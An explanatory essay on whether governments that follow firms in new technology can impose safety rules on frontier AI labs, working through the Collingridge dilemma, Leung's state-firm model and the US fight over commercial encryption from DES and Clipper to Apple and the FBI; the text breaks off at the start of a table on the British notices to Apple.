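# Governments that follow firms on new technology, and whether they can impose safety rules on frontier AI labs

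## What it means for a government to follow firms

The United States government built and owned the first atomic bombs. It paid for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced them, hired or contracted the people who worked on it, and decided what the weapons were for. Today, companies design, train and own the leading AI models and decide who may use them. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own and five more with universities. Academic institutions alone produced one, and other bodies two. The research group Epoch AI picks the models for this count by hand, so it is not a census, but the imbalance is very large.

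A government that owns a technology can change it by instructing its own staff, but if a company owns the technology, the government has to persuade, pay or compel the company to change it. Ownership doesn't stop other countries from developing the same technology. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that some American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested one of its own in 1949. Still, the US government could decide how its own bombs were made without a private owner's consent.

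A *follower state* is a government that responds to a technology after others have decided how it is designed and spread. *Ratification after the fact* means a law, standard or official agreement that adopts what firms already do, with little change. A *safety requirement* is a rule that obliges a firm to reduce a risk and is backed by a penalty or a power to stop the activity. A *voluntary commitment* is a firm's public promise to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own. The most important AI firms here are the *frontier labs*, the companies that develop models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

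These terms can overlap. A follower state may act late and still impose a safety requirement that the whole industry opposed. A statute with heavy fines may only ratify existing practice. If every lab already tests its models for a certain danger, a law that punishes labs for skipping the test changes nothing at first, though it may stop a lab from dropping the test later.

Calling a government a follower means that others chose the technology's design. The government may still have paid for the research, and it may still set the rules. Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), recounts how the US government paid for the founding research in biotechnology but did not direct it. Companies turned the results into products, and Congress later restricted foreign researchers' part in sensitive work. In aerospace, the government also paid, but it steered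 the work towards military needs and, as the main customer, kept its influence for decades. Funding a field, even for thirty years, therefore does not guarantee a government a say in the products, and a government can write strict rules for products it never funded.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in 1980 why a technology is hard to control both early and late in its life. Early on, a government could change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase that *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes from his book.

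In a hypothetical case, a firm starts to sell a new kind of home battery. In the first year 1,000 are in use, and switching to a safer design would cost the firm $2 million. Officials estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the present design causes fires, and $1 billion in damage if it does. The expected damage is 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million. That is less than the cost of the new design, so by their own estimate the officials should leave the firm alone. By the tenth year, fires have shown that the design is dangerous. There are 5 million batteries in people's homes, and each costs $120 to replace. The total is $600 million, 300 times the cost of changing the design in the first year. If fitters can replace a million batteries a year, the work will take five years, and some of the faulty batteries will catch fire before they are replaced.

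Late control is still possible, since a government may decide to make the firm pay the $600 million. But the firm now has a great deal to lose, and so do its suppliers and fitters, who had no stake in the first year. Ratification is cheaper because a rule that accepts the existing design requires no replacements.

A government also needs more than knowledge of the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, divides the capacity to intervene into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A state can have the legal authority and still lack engineers who understand the product. Outsiders are also learning less about how the leading AI models work, which complicates Collingridge's assumption that harms become apparent with time. By Stanford HAI's count, developers withheld the training code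 for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Genus and Stirling list remedies that Collingridge proposed for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate error, and managing how a technology becomes entrenched. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one that depends on a few very large, specialised plants. The best argument for consulting history is Collingridge's view that earlier, similar decisions might provide the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes, even while the new technology is poorly understood.

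### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

Leung tried to turn such histories into a general model of what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across much of the economy and could bring vast wealth and also affect national security. The model's three actors have fixed aims. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from risk; firms want profit; researchers want to pursue their research. Who holds the research money and the capacity to innovate changes over time, as do how tightly the law constrains them and how much the public worries.

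In the *emergence* phase, a technology's prospects are too uncertain for most private investors, so the state funds work in universities and government laboratories. *Commercialisation* begins when firms see a market. Private money replaces public money, the ability to innovate becomes concentrated in companies, and the state comes to depend on them for technology that its armed forces want. In the *contestation* phase, a few firms dominate and their conflicts with the state intensify, often after an accident or misuse has frightened the public. The state then relies on the one resource that firms and researchers lack, the power to make law. On this account, following firms is a stage between funding a technology and legislating about it.

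Leung worked the model out on three American cases and then applied it to AI. Her dates for the phases are these:

| Technology | Emergence | Commercialisation | Contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | from 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | from 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | from 1991 |
| AI, as of 2019 | 1956–2012 | from 2013 | not yet reached |

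Going by these dates, contestation began 44 years after emergence in aerospace, 48 in biotechnology and 21 in cryptography. Another historian might choose different dates, and three cases from one country are too few for an average to mean much.

The model's fit with history is weaker evidence than it looks. Leung drew the model from earlier scholarship and what she calls "general intuition", then refined it against the same cases she used to check it. Even so, part of it failed the check. She had expected the public to turn on firms that sold technology to the state, but found this only in cryptography. Aerospace fit the model least, because its firms depended on government contracts. Leung concluded that a state has more power over an industry when it is the indispensable customer, and is more likely to pass laws against that industry's interests, as the United States did with export controls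 on satellites. In all three cases, though, the state tried harder to stop firms from spreading the technology abroad as the technology matured.

Leung's main prediction for AI, based on that pattern, was that the US government would constrain AI firms more and more, above all through *export controls*, which require a government licence before a product, software or knowledge goes to foreign countries or persons. She rejected the view that the firms had become too big to regulate. She expected export controls to work poorly on software, given their record with cryptography, and to anger both firms and scientists. She also predicted that some AI firms would sell willingly to the military while others refused, and that AI researchers, who had just pushed Google out of a Pentagon drone-imaging project, would lose influence over time. She allowed that AI might break the pattern if firms became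 more powerful than ever before, or if rivalry with China let the state direct its industry far more firmly than in the past.

The forecast about export controls soon began to come true. Vermeer notes that by 2023 the US Commerce Department was restricting exports of the hardware developers need to train frontier models. Restricting chips fits Vermeer's finding that governments control physical things more easily than code or knowledge. It also fits the idea of a *chokepoint*, a node, such as a chip supplier, that a government can control to restrict everyone who depends on it.

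An export control, however, limits who abroad may obtain a technology, and a lab can comply fully without making the model it sells at home any less risky. State control could therefore grow as Leung forecast without any rule that makes AI safer. She also thought it plausible that a state would be slower to constrain a technology with civilian origins, among which she counted AI, though her cases could not test this.

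### The argument that governments built AI

In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that governments fostered the technology they now claim to be chasing. They reject the idea that technology advances while law trails behind, which the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the law-lag narrative. They point out that since at least 2017, states have published strategies to speed AI from the laboratory into the economy. Canada and France set up national programmes, Britain offered tax breaks, and in May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new research institutes. Their argument builds on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's claim in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that the US government has often been the source of the most radical innovations and has created markets as well as regulating them.

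Most of Doezema and Frahm's evidence is too recent to support their claim. By 2017, companies were spending far more than such government programmes. According to Leung, Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development of all kinds that year and Alphabet spent $13.9 billion, while the US federal budget for 2019 included $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems.

Leung's history of the earlier decades supports them better. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), founded in 1958, paid for AI research at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, largely without conditions. Critical official reports in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973 led both governments to cut their funding, and the field stalled. In 1983 DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to a new programme for military uses of AI, including a self-driving land vehicle. The results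 disappointed its managers, who cut it back severely, and AI stalled again. Leung judges that the two early booms probably would not have happened without the state. Private investors took over only from the early 2000s, and put more than $17 billion into AI between 2009 and 2014.

China's government has stayed more involved in funding AI. Stanford HAI estimates that Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Quartz's summary of the same report puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The guidance funds' total covers more than two decades, so it is not directly comparable with either figure, but it is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that private firms lead and the state follows in funding Chinese AI.

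Public money laid the foundations of AI, so the US government has been "following" firms only since companies took over the funding and design. Its early funding does not give it control over the technology today. ARPA attached few conditions to its grants even in the 1960s, and those grants give officials no right to inspect a model now.

Doezema and Frahm's more useful point is about motive. They quote President Barack Obama, who said in 2016 that regulation should stay minimal while AI was young, and they note that at least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. A government may hold back because it wants the industry to grow, in which case it could end the delay by changing its mind. A change of mind will not be enough if the government lacks the staff, the information or the legal powers to act. The two cases look alike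 from outside, so telling them apart takes evidence of what officials wanted and what they tried.

### Five questions for comparing cases

Five questions draw out that evidence and let one technology stand beside another:

1. Who moved first? The answer should keep payment, design and rules apart.
2. What did the government want? It may have wanted safety, but also access for its police, an advantage over a rival country, or growth.
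3. Which tool did it use? A licence, a ban, a standard, a purchase and a request differ greatly in force.
4. What changed in the firms' conduct?
5. How long did it take, from the first attempt to the change?

The question about conduct is the most useful one for distinguishing a safety requirement that works from one that only ratifies what firms already do. It is also the hardest to answer, because it requires a comparison with what the firms would have done anyway. Suppose nine of ten firms already fit a safety device, and a new law requires all ten to do so. The law's sponsors may take credit for all ten, but it has changed the conduct of only one.

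The choice of cases matters as much as the questions. Leung weighed seven candidate technologies and kept the three that scored highest overall on economic value, importance for security and breadth of use. Leung excluded nuclear technology, which scored high on the first two but low on breadth. That was reasonable for a study of technologies that resemble AI, but it removed the case in which a state held the most control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and concluded that differences between the two fields can make the comparison more useful, because it helps to know why a policy that succeeded with nuclear technology would fail with AI.

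The opposite selection, using only cases in which a government adopted what firms already did, would mislead more badly because it would guarantee the finding that governments always ratify firms' practices. Medicines and cars therefore belong in the comparison, since companies built both industries and strict law came later.

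## Commercial encryption in the United States, 1973 to 2000

For decades after the Second World War, American research on encryption took place largely inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the 1970s academics began to publish methods of their own, and companies began to sell them. The NSA tried for about 25 years to keep strong encryption out of wide use. It gave up most of that effort in January 2000, but by then it had changed what American companies sold at home and abroad.

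### Keys, key length and public keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret number, and the algorithm is the set of rules for scrambling and unscrambling with it. A good algorithm can be public, because its security depends only on the key. Computers store a key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Three bits allow eight keys, four allow sixteen, and every further bit doubles the number. If the algorithm has no flaw that offers a shortcut, an eavesdropper has to try keys one by one, a method called brute force, and will on average find the right one after trying half of them.

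In older encryption systems, sender and receiver use the same key, so they have to exchange it safely in advance. An army can send the key by courier, but two strangers who want to do business over a computer network cannot. Public-key cryptography gives each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that person, and a private key, which decrypts them.

A toy version of RSA, the best-known public-key system, shows how this can work. Suppose Ana publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send her the number 4, Ben raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Ana's private number is 7. She raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who wants Ana's private number must first find the two prime numbers that multiply to 33. These are easy to find, 3 and 11, but finding them is far harder for the very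 long numbers that real systems use.

The same arithmetic in reverse order makes a digital signature. Ana raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. Anyone can raise 16 to the power 3, divide by 33 and get 4 back, which proves that the sender holds Ana's private number. Software that can sign with RSA therefore contains most of what it needs to encrypt with RSA, which later mattered a great deal to the NSA.

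### The Data Encryption Standard

The government made the first move towards commercial encryption. In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, invited the public to submit an algorithm for protecting sensitive but unclassified data. According to NIST's official history, *Data Encryption Standard*, the Bureau received nothing suitable until it repeated the call in August 1974. IBM then submitted an algorithm from its Lucifer family, which it had developed mainly for financial customers. The Bureau lacked the expertise to judge it, so it asked the NSA for help. In 1977 a modified Lucifer became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with a 56-bit key.

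IBM had started with a longer key, though accounts differ on how long. Landau's *Under the Radar* (2014) gives 64 bits for an earlier IBM design. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* puts the key IBM submitted at 112 bits, and eWeek's *We Owe Much to DES* gives 128. Accounts also differ on how the NSA got IBM to shorten the key. Leung writes that IBM weakened the algorithm at the agency's insistence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and that IBM made the decisions itself. None of these accounts suggests that IBM wanted a shorter key for its own reasons.

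Each bit that IBM removed halved the time needed to try every key. A machine from 1998 gives a sense of scale. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built it from custom chips for about $130,000 by NIST's account, and it found a DES key in 4.5 days on average. If it could test keys of any length at the same speed, it would need these times:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average time to find the key |
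|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 207,000 years |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10³³ | 890 trillion years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ years |

If Lucifer's key had 64 bits, cutting it to 56 made searching every key 2⁸, or 256, times faster. If it had 128 bits, the cut made the search 4.7 billion trillion times faster, which made an infeasible search possible, though still expensive.

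People disagreed from the start about how much it would cost to break the standard by trying every key. According to the Senate staff report, Bureau officials told a workshop in August 1976 that their own machines would need 17,000 years to do it. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build and then need six months to ten years to complete the search. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Stanford researchers, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in a day. They argued that only an organisation like the NSA could afford one at the time, but that the standard would be worthless by 1990.

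The critics were too pessimistic by several years. In 1997 a large network of computers became the first to crack a DES message by brute force, which took about five months. Most of the scientists the Senate staff consulted had correctly expected the standard to be adequate for at least five to ten years. But the critics were right to warn that DES would be very hard to replace once it was in wide use, which is the late half of Collingridge's dilemma. It was still a federal standard 23 years after its adoption, though by then the government recommended running it three times with different keys.

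The NSA had also recommended changes to the S-boxes, the algorithm's central tables, which substitute one group of bits for another. Critics suspected a hidden weakness that would let the agency read DES messages. Researchers later found that the design in fact resisted a kind of attack that IBM and the NSA knew about in 1975 but the public did not. The agency therefore helped protect DES against shortcuts but left it open to brute force, for which few organisations had as much computing power as the NSA.

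### Pressure on researchers

While the Bureau was settling on DES, the NSA lost control of cryptographic research. Diffie, Hellman and Ralph Merkle, a graduate student at the University of California, invented public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in 1977 with RSA, named for their initials. Vermeer notes that the academics who made the breakthrough had grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. A federal agency had therefore paid for work that the NSA wanted to keep secret.

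According to Leung, NSA officials told Fred Weingarten, who ran the NSF's computer research division, in 1977 that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over cryptography research. When Weingarten challenged this, they backed down and offered instead to review grant proposals on cryptography, which the NSF accepted. The Senate committee found that the NSA had not pressured the NSF to refuse grants, but that NSA officials had expressed concern about certain grants and asked to take part in reviewing them, so the two accounts differ largely over what counts as pressure. The NSF continued to fund the research.

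In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at its coming conference might break export law. The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone, as a member of the institute. The conference went ahead, and several universities backed their professors. In 1978 the NSA tried to block patents by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance researcher, with secrecy orders under a 1951 law. Both cases reached the press, and the agency withdrew the orders.

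Adleman had a similar experience in 1980, when the NSF told him that the NSA insisted on paying for the cryptographic part of his grant. Adleman was ready to go public. Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, telephoned to apologise and called it a mistake. The NSF approved the proposal that December and promised to coordinate its support for such research with the NSA, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

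Inman had more success when he sought voluntary cooperation. At his request, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which rejected compulsory limits on publication but agreed to a voluntary scheme in which researchers sent their papers to the NSA before publishing them. Many complied, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than one paper in ten. Vermeer credits the agency's early success to this kind of consensus with academics about what national security legitimately required. But the scheme had no way to deal with people who refused. When the NSA later demanded that a paper by Merkle stay unpublished, his employer, Xerox, agreed, but a reviewer who objected leaked it on the internet and the agency dropped its demand.

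### The fight over standards

In a 1987 letter, an NSA deputy director warned that the wide use of DES could tempt a hostile intelligence service to mount a large-scale attack on it. The agency announced that it would no longer support the standard at its five-yearly review in 1988, and proposed to replace it with its own secret algorithms, in tamper-proof chips that it would supply to approved organisations.

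The banks, which had already spent heavily on DES equipment, objected most strongly. Many companies also suspected that the NSA would be able to read whatever its own chips encrypted. A spokesman for the American Bankers' Association complained that the industry had lost "valuable momentum" in improving security because of the episode. Industry's strongest argument for keeping DES was the money already invested in it, and the Bureau renewed it as a government standard in 1988 over the NSA's objections.

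A 1984 directive by President Ronald Reagan widened the NSA's authority over civilian computer security. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, however, Congress gave the job of setting standards for unclassified federal systems to the Bureau, soon to be renamed NIST, with technical advice from the NSA. In 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement that gave the NSA back much of the authority it had lost under the law. The agreement created a working group with three members from each agency and let either side send disputes up to cabinet secretaries or even the president.

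NIST opened the group's first meeting, in May 1989, by asking for a standard for digital signatures. It favoured RSA, which much of the industry already used. The NSA did not object to digital signatures, but approving RSA for signing would have helped RSA encryption to spread, which the NSA did not want. After 18 meetings in 13 months, two exasperated NIST officials wrote that "these issues aren't technical, they're policy".

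In August 1991 NIST gave way to the NSA and proposed the agency's algorithm for digital signatures. More than 100 companies, trade associations and individuals sent comments, the great majority of them hostile. Many complained that the algorithm was incompatible with RSA, and cryptographers pointed out that its key was too short to be safe. NIST lengthened the key but kept the algorithm, and adopted it in May 1994. After five years the NSA had its federal standard, but the standard bound only the government's own purchases, and private buyers could carry on using RSA.

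### Export controls as a brake on American products

Export law gave the NSA a stronger tool. The State Department classed encryption as a munition because the market for it after the war was almost entirely military, and continued to do so long after banks and software firms needed it. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, both then at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, which wanted looser rules, describe the system in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was hard for a company that sold through dealers. Approval took weeks or months, and officials could refuse even when the buyer could get an equally strong product from another country. Leung adds that the reasons for a refusal were often secret and that firms could not appeal.

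The law did not restrict encryption sales between Americans, and Diffie and Landau say that nobody made a serious effort to get Congress to restrict them. The export rules weakened domestic products anyway. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and encryption works best when engineers build it into a product from the beginning. A company could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but that cost more, the two versions had to work together, and foreign buyers would know they were getting the weaker one. Most companies sold the weak version to everybody. An export rule affected domestic customers again in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two AI models worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

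In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, the company that sold RSA software, to give quick approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month, so it was too weak to protect a company's plans or staff records. But even weak encryption would have overwhelmed an interception system if enough of the world's messages used it, because intercepted messages must be filtered within a fraction of a second and encrypted text can't be filtered by content.

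### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration announced a plan to give Americans strong encryption while letting the police decrypt their communications. The NSA had designed a chip, called Clipper, for telephones and other devices that carry speech. Its algorithm, Skipjack, used an 80-bit key, which would take nearly 17 million (2²⁴) times as long to find by brute force as a DES key. In return, users of the chip would have to accept *key escrow*, in which a third party holds a copy of an encryption key so that officials can obtain it.

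The government would split each chip's key into two parts and give one to each of two government agencies. Police with a court order could collect both parts, combine them and listen to the calls. Splitting the key prevents either agency from using it alone. For example, if a four-bit key is 1011, one agency could hold a random string, 0110, and the other could hold 1101, which has a 1 wherever the random string differs from the key and a 0 wherever they match. Comparing the two strings in the same way gives back 1011, but either string alone is consistent with all sixteen possible keys.

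The scheme was voluntary, so the government had to make it attractive. Skipjack was much stronger than anything industry could then export, and the State Department said it would relax the export rules for products that contained the chip. NIST announced that it would not renew DES in 1998, which would leave Skipjack as the only official standard for unclassified data. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices from AT&T to create a market for them.

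NIST's public notice drew 320 comments, and all but two were negative. Three federal bodies opposed the standard, namely the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Agency for International Development. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, collected nearly 50,000 signatures against it. Companies doubted that anyone abroad would buy a telephone if the US government held the keys to it. Civil liberties groups feared that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and FBI files made public in 1995 supported that fear. Researchers at AT&T, which made the devices, found that users could easily bypass the escrow mechanism, so a criminal could have kept Skipjack's protection while shutting the police out.

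NIST adopted the standard regardless, but few people bought the product. AT&T sold 9,000 devices to the Justice Department and fewer than 8,000 to everyone else. According to Landau, most of those other devices went to buyers in Venezuela and several Middle Eastern countries. The government therefore bought more than half of all the Clipper devices ever sold. Its standard, its purchase and its export concession could not make private buyers want the chip.

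In July 1996 the administration tried again with "key recovery", which critics called Clipper II. It used software instead of a chip, and a "trusted third party" outside the government would keep the keys and hand them over when served with a warrant. Companies that adopted it would again get easier exports, and they had two years to comply. Thirteen computer and software makers, including Intel and Microsoft, proposed a different scheme. In 1997 a group of leading cryptographers published a paper on the technical limits of any system that stores spare keys for the authorities. Few customers anywhere adopted key recovery.

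Both plans did give the government more time. In November 1993, Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to free widely available encryption software from most export controls. Two days before the vote, Vice President Al Gore wrote that the administration was about to propose a key-recovery system that would achieve much the same thing. Cantwell dropped the bill, and the controls lasted another six years.

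### How the controls fell

The controls became harder to defend over those six years because buyers could increasingly get strong encryption elsewhere. In the early 1990s the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it. Foreign companies thus made 42 per cent of the products, though the count does not measure sales. Some American firms, including Sun and RSA Data Security, supplied strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries. Industry cited lost sales in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

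An individual could defeat the controls by giving software away. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and volunteers abroad, including in Amsterdam and Auckland, helped improve it. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped the investigation in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the program's full source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did nothing about it.

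The most influential criticism came from a 16-member National Research Council committee that Congress and the agencies could not easily dismiss as a lobby. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, recommended that federal policy should "promote and encourage the widespread use of cryptography". The report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and that the export rules had weakened products inside the United States too. Tech Monitor reported that the committee also opposed an aggressive push for key escrow, though it supported pilot projects. The committee was more cautious than industry about the commercial benefits of ending the controls, warning that this would not by itself guarantee American companies a market abroad.

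Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer, challenged the export controls under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. He wanted to publish an encryption algorithm and a program that implemented it, but the export rules required a licence because foreigners might read them. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring government permission to publish is a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow. He won in the district court and then before three judges of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that controls on encryption might affect the rights of everyone who stood to benefit from it, as well as cryptographers' rights. The appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a rehearing took place. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore added to the pressure on the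 government but did not settle whether the controls were constitutional.

The administration relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which licenses goods with both civilian and military uses. The officials who handled the licences moved too, so applicants expected little to change. In September 1998 Gore announced that companies could send encryption products to their own foreign subsidiaries and that reviews would be simpler. On 14 January 2000 the government published rules that let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length without a licence. Custom products still needed licences in some cases, and sales to foreign governments faced stricter terms.

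The change suited the NSA better than it seemed to. Several bills to end the controls had reached the floor of Congress, and Landau explains that the agency preferred new regulations, which the administration could shape, to a broad law, which it could not. Strong foreign encryption and fibre-optic cables were already making interception harder. The NSA was shifting towards breaking into computer networks, where it could read information before it was encrypted, and giving way on exports helped it bargain for the funding. The FBI had no such alternative and still opposed the change.

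Other governments influenced the timing. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states to coordinate their controls on arms and related technology, extended their lists to strong encryption. But each member applies the lists through its own laws, and in 2000 the European Union abolished controls on encryption traded between its members. The Clinton administration then did the same for exports to the union's fifteen members and some other countries. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) treats the European decision as the practical end of the old system. That decision seems to have been the final prompt rather than the main cause, because the January rules had already given American industry most of what it wanted.

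### What the controls achieved and what they cost

From the late 1970s to 2000, the United States slowed the spread of strong encryption with export controls, which never applied to domestic sales. Even the FBI accepted that the controls "may well have slowed" it. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because ordinary businesses did not find encryption indispensable until online payments took off in the mid-1990s. Customers were also slow to ask for encryption after it became legal to export. Google did not encrypt Gmail by default until 2010, and only after intruders had broken into users' accounts. The controls therefore explain only part of the delay, and nobody has measured how much.

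The delay helped the NSA most with people who didn't think about security and used whatever came with their computers. Vermeer judges that it helped much less against determined users, who could still get strong encryption and who probably worried the agency most. Police fears also proved exaggerated, at least at first. FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress in 1997 that unbreakable encryption would devastate the fight against crime. Landau reports that only one of the state wiretaps that involved encryption between 2000 and 2011 could not be decrypted. Those figures cover only criminal cases, so they don't measure the effect on foreign intelligence.

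The damage to security outlasted the export controls. Officials had limited key lengths to help them listen to foreigners, and engineers complied by writing a weak "export-grade" option into common standards. That option stayed in the software after the law changed. If an attacker can trick a system into using it, the attacker only has to break the weak encryption. In 2015, researchers found serious flaws of this kind in software that protected web traffic. Vermeer also links the practice of weakening encryption for export to vulnerabilities that came to light in 2023 in a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries.

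The encryption dispute also differs from one over AI safety rules because the NSA and the FBI were willing to make products less secure so that they could read users' messages. Companies and independent experts usually asked for better protection. If an AI lab resisted a safety requirement, customers and outside researchers might well side with the government. Buyers may have no strong reason to reject an AI model that has passed a safety test, whereas they had one to reject Clipper.

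The government sometimes acted before firms did, and people outside industry did some of the most important work. The Bureau asked for a standard before IBM offered one. Academics with federal grants made the central invention, and Zimmermann, working alone, made it widely available for email. Firms turned the inventions into products and did most of the lobbying, but some also worked with the NSA, as AT&T did on Clipper. The government kept the power to choose its own standard and used it again in 1997, when NIST opened a worldwide public competition to replace DES. Two Belgian researchers designed the winner, which was announced in 2000, and the NSA approved it for protecting American secrets in 2003.

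## Government demands for access to encrypted phones and messages since 2001

After January 2000 American companies could export strong encryption, but for some years few customers used it. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law to force companies to give the police access to encrypted data, but he dropped the idea within weeks. Officials renewed the demand when companies began to switch on strong encryption for everyone. In 2014 Apple changed its phones so that it could no longer unlock them for the police, and in April 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of its billion users. Officials now had to ask companies to redesign products that people already relied on.

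### Why a firm without a key cannot hand one over

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation hold the keys to read it. Each phone makes its own pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the messaging company, which passes it to anyone who wants to message that phone. The company's servers carry scrambled messages and never receive a private key. Police with a warrant can get the scrambled messages from the company, and perhaps records of who wrote to whom, but not the readable text.

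A company that doesn't hold the keys would have to change its software before it could hand over messages. It could send out an update that copies each message before encrypting it. It could also add another public key to a conversation, so that the sender's phone encrypts an extra copy for the police. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested the second method in 2018. Users would see two people in a conversation when there were really three. The next year, 47 companies, campaign groups and experts objected that the app would have to deceive its users about who was listening.

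### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Police shot both dead, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook's employer, the county health department, had issued to him. Apple gave the FBI the phone's cloud backups, which it had the keys to decrypt, but the latest was made six weeks before the attack. Anything newer was on the phone, which was locked with a passcode nobody knew.

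The FBI could not use a computer to guess the passcode to Farook's phone quickly, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, imposed growing delays between guesses, and required someone to tap in each guess by hand. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write software that would remove these obstacles. Each guess takes such a phone about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes. The FBI could not write the software itself, because an iPhone accepts only system software that carries Apple's digital signature.

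The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld its use to make a telephone company help the police record dialled numbers. By prosecutors' count, Apple had complied with at least 70 orders to extract data from older phones.

Apple replied that this order went much further, because six to ten engineers would have to spend two to four weeks weakening their own product. Congress had required telephone carriers to build in wiretaps but had never placed a similar duty on phone makers, and Apple argued that a judge could not use a general law from 1789 to impose one. It also argued, as Bernstein had in the 1990s, that code is speech, and that the government could not compel it. Outside court, Apple mostly warned that the software could be used on other people's phones, because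 criminals might steal it and other prosecutors would ask for it.

The government answered that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it after use. But the Manhattan district attorney already had 175 locked iPhones he wanted to open, so Apple had good reason to expect more orders. On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused a similar request in a drugs case, though his decision did not bind other courts.

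On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it another way to unlock the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether a judge can order a firm to weaken its product. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's technical units had communicated poorly. A contractor for one unit was close to opening the phone around the time prosecutors went to court.

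### The British notices to Apple

In December 2022 Apple began to close the route that had given the FBI Farook's backups. A new optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, moved the keys for most data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, to the user's own devices. Apple lists ten categories of data that the setting covers, and *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) describes who holds the keys in each case:

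| Data in iCloud | Keys by default | Keys with Advanced Data Protection |
|---|---|---|
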